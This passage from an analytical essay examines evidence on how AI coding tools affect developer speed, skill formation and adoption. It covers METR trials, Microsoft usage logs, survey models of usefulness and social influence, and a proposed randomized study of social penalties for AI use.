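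The best-known case is an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In it, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in established open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of the time, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

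Those tools are now more than a year and a half old, and the developers knew their projects unusually well, so we can't infer much from the result about AI's effect on speed today. It is still good evidence that a person can be sincerely wrong about whether AI is helping.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals for both estimates included no effect (from 38% faster to 9% slower, and from 15% faster to 9% slower).

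These figures are probably too low, because the trial missed the work where AI helped most. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

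A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out a few tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI finishes in two hours each. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of about two thirds. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will show a saving of only 5%.

Developers have some idea of where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's reworking of the data, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So a developer's opinion about a particular task is better evidence of AI's benefit than a general feeling of being faster.

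By 2026 the evidence that AI speeds up coding was much stronger. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up command-line agents in January merged about 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have otherwise. The gain did not fade noticeably. The engineers had chosen to start early, which could inflate the figure, but the researchers found no effect, as expected, when they repeated the calculation for a date before the rollout. They also warn that merged pull requests are an imperfect measure of output.

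According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. The researchers attribute the gap to the steps that people still do themselves. This helps explain why a developer can feel that AI has transformed their work while a director sees much less change.

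People still give high estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimate of how much more valuable AI made their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that nobody needed much, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

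An opinion of AI can also go out of date within months. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. The pilot compared two models, so it can't show how either compares with working by hand. But a developer who gave up on AI after a disappointing month in 2025 was judging quite different tools from the ones colleagues use now. Those colleagues may see the developer as stubborn, even though the judgment was fair at the time.

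### Learning less

An experiment also supports the wish to keep one's skills, which tied for the most common reason among the scientists. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin describe it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They had 52 software engineers, mostly juniors, complete coding tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just done.

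The group with AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the group without it, and finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, concluded that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had little commercial reason to publish this result.

The experiment measured what people failed to learn, not whether they lost skills they already had. Some participants who used AI did well, especially those who asked it to explain things rather than just write the code. The quiz came straight after the task, so it's unclear how long the gap would last or whether it would shrink with practice. The weakness in debugging still matters, because developers have to find the faults when an agent's code goes wrong. A junior developer who wants to write some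 code by hand therefore has a practical reason, whatever their colleagues think.

### Usefulness and social influence in one model

Technology acceptance research tries to measure practical and social causes together. Researchers ask people to rate statements about a tool, group the answers into beliefs, and estimate how strongly each belief correlates with the intention to use it. The beliefs usually include expected usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, available support, and social influence, which is people's belief that those who matter to them think they should use the tool.

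In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 154 developers who already used generative AI at small and medium-sized Italian companies. *Exploring Individual Factors in the Adoption of LLMs* (2025) uses a survey of 188 software practitioners in 13 countries. An earlier paper from the same project, *Investigating the Role of Cultural Values in Adopting Large Language Models* (2024), gives the date of those answers as June 2024. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

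| Belief | Intention to keep using AI (154 developers) | Intention to use AI (188 practitioners) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Habit | Not included | 0.265 |
| Enjoyment | 0.244 | 0.130 |
| Ease of use | 0.220 | 0.114* |
| Support available | 0.042* | −0.015* |
| Social influence | Dropped before the test | −0.061* |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. If two Italian developers agree on everything except usefulness, and one is a standard deviation more positive about it, that developer's intention to continue will be 0.476 standard deviations higher on average, or about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Usefulness matters most by a wide margin in both samples.

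Calefato and colleagues go further in their summary, stating that social and organisational factors "played no significant role". But they didn't test social influence, because their three questions about it produced inconsistent answers and they removed it from the model. They think this is because respondents were free to choose whether to use AI. About 94% of those who answered the question said that their use was voluntary.

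There may be a simpler reason. Respondents to the other survey rated their agreement with statements such as "people who influence my behavior think that I should use LLMs" (the language models behind chatbots). Dorota couldn't give a sensible answer, because her director thinks she should use the agent and Henrik thinks she shouldn't. She might choose the middle of the scale and appear to be under no pressure.

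Questions about social influence measure encouragement to use a tool. They don't measure whether colleagues would think less of someone for using it, or whether a manager would hold someone's doubts about it against them. A coefficient near zero for social influence therefore doesn't test either risk to a person's reputation.

The effect of usefulness may also be overstated. If a respected colleague persuades a developer that the agent is good, this appears in the model as a belief that the agent is useful, though the cause was social. People also rated usefulness and intention in the same sitting. When Calefato and colleagues checked how the answers grouped, the questions on usefulness, enjoyment and intention fell into one group, so "this helps me" and "I'll keep using it" may be close to the same opinion. A single questionnaire can't show whether usefulness drives use, but a trial that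 improved the tool for some developers and not others could.

These surveys also can't tell us much about people whom social pressure has kept away from AI. Calefato and colleagues questioned only users, and the other survey required some familiarity with the tools and excluded anyone whose employer made them use AI. These criteria leave out many of the people most likely to have felt pressure to use AI or to avoid it.

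In the survey of 188 practitioners, social influence was associated with more frequent use of AI for looking up information (0.241) and for help with decisions (0.177), but not for writing code. The researchers tested eight factors against five uses, and about two of those 40 tests would look meaningful by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for looking up information, but the result for decisions is less certain. *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026) reports another regression, in which developers who used AI often and found it easy to integrate intended to use it more, while company policy made no detectable difference.

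Other people seem to matter more in Microsoft's logs, where colleagues' use of the new agent was strongly associated with trying it and less strongly with keeping it. Engineers who had already been merging the most code were among the most likely to keep using it, with 31% higher odds than those who had merged none. So colleagues may matter more than the work itself when people decide whether to try a tool, and less when they decide whether to keep using it. That would explain why the logs differ from the Italian survey, which covered only people who had already started. But Murphy-Hill et al. say they can't separate the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar people to work together.

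### Does the penalty explain low adoption?

In an experiment by Acar and colleagues, engineers at one company marked down authors who had used AI. The company's records show that only 41% had tried the coding assistant after a year. Fear of being judged may have kept people from using it, but neither the experiment nor the records show that it did.

The penalty can keep people from using the assistant only if they expect it, and most of the surveyed engineers didn't. Each additional point of expected harm on the seven-point scale was associated with 24% lower odds of using the assistant. Even if fear caused that whole association and the company could bring everyone down to the lowest score, adoption would rise only from 41% to about 46%. Fear could explain most of the non-use only if the survey severely understated it.

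Low adoption may have caused the penalty, rather than the reverse, since non-adopters imposed nearly all of it. The quality of the tool could also explain both. If the 2024 assistant was mediocre, sensible engineers would avoid it and might also doubt the judgment of a colleague who relied on it. Some engineers may have preferred a different AI tool, and their use of it wouldn't appear in records of the company's own assistant.

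In Almog's study, freelancers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see their reliance on it, so fear of judgment plausibly discourages AI use. But the job took only half an hour, so the study can't show how much that fear matters to an engineer who has a year to decide whether to try a tool.

### A study that could show the link

A large company about to introduce a new agent could test how much of the reaction is social. It would first ask engineers, in confidence, how they expect colleagues to judge people who use AI, and have reviewers rate code with and without an AI label, as Acar and colleagues did. It would then randomly assign half its teams to keep AI use private, with no labels on code and no individual usage figures for managers. On the other teams, reviewers would see which changes involved the agent. Three months later, the company would count how many engineers in each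 group were still using the agent.

If the social penalty for using AI keeps people away from the agent, teams whose use is private should use it more than teams whose use is visible. The difference should be largest among engineers who expected harsh judgment and in teams whose reviewers marked AI users down. If both groups used the agent equally, even in teams with harsh reviewers, the company would have to look for another explanation, starting with whether the agent is good at their work.

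The same study could also measure that by using a second random draw to give half of the teams in each group an agent that specialists had set up for the team's own code. If privacy raised use by two percentage points and the better set-up raised it by ten, the company would know to fix the set-up first. The study would finally provide a direct comparison of a social cause and a practical one.

Making AI use visible can either discourage or encourage it, though, depending on whether the person who sees it is a sceptical reviewer or a director who wants high usage. If the company showed AI use to both, the effects could cancel out and look like no effect. It should therefore show AI use only to reviewers, and keep the figures from managers in every team.

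The study would need some 4,200 people on each side to detect a three-point difference when about 40% of engineers use the agent. The company would need to assign whole teams, because teammates talk. People on the same team also tend to behave alike, so with teams of ten and modest similarity, the number nearly doubles to about 8,000 on each side. The company that Acar and colleagues studied has 28,698 engineers, which is enough. A firm with 300 developers could detect only differences of about 22 points or more, so a null result there would mean very little.
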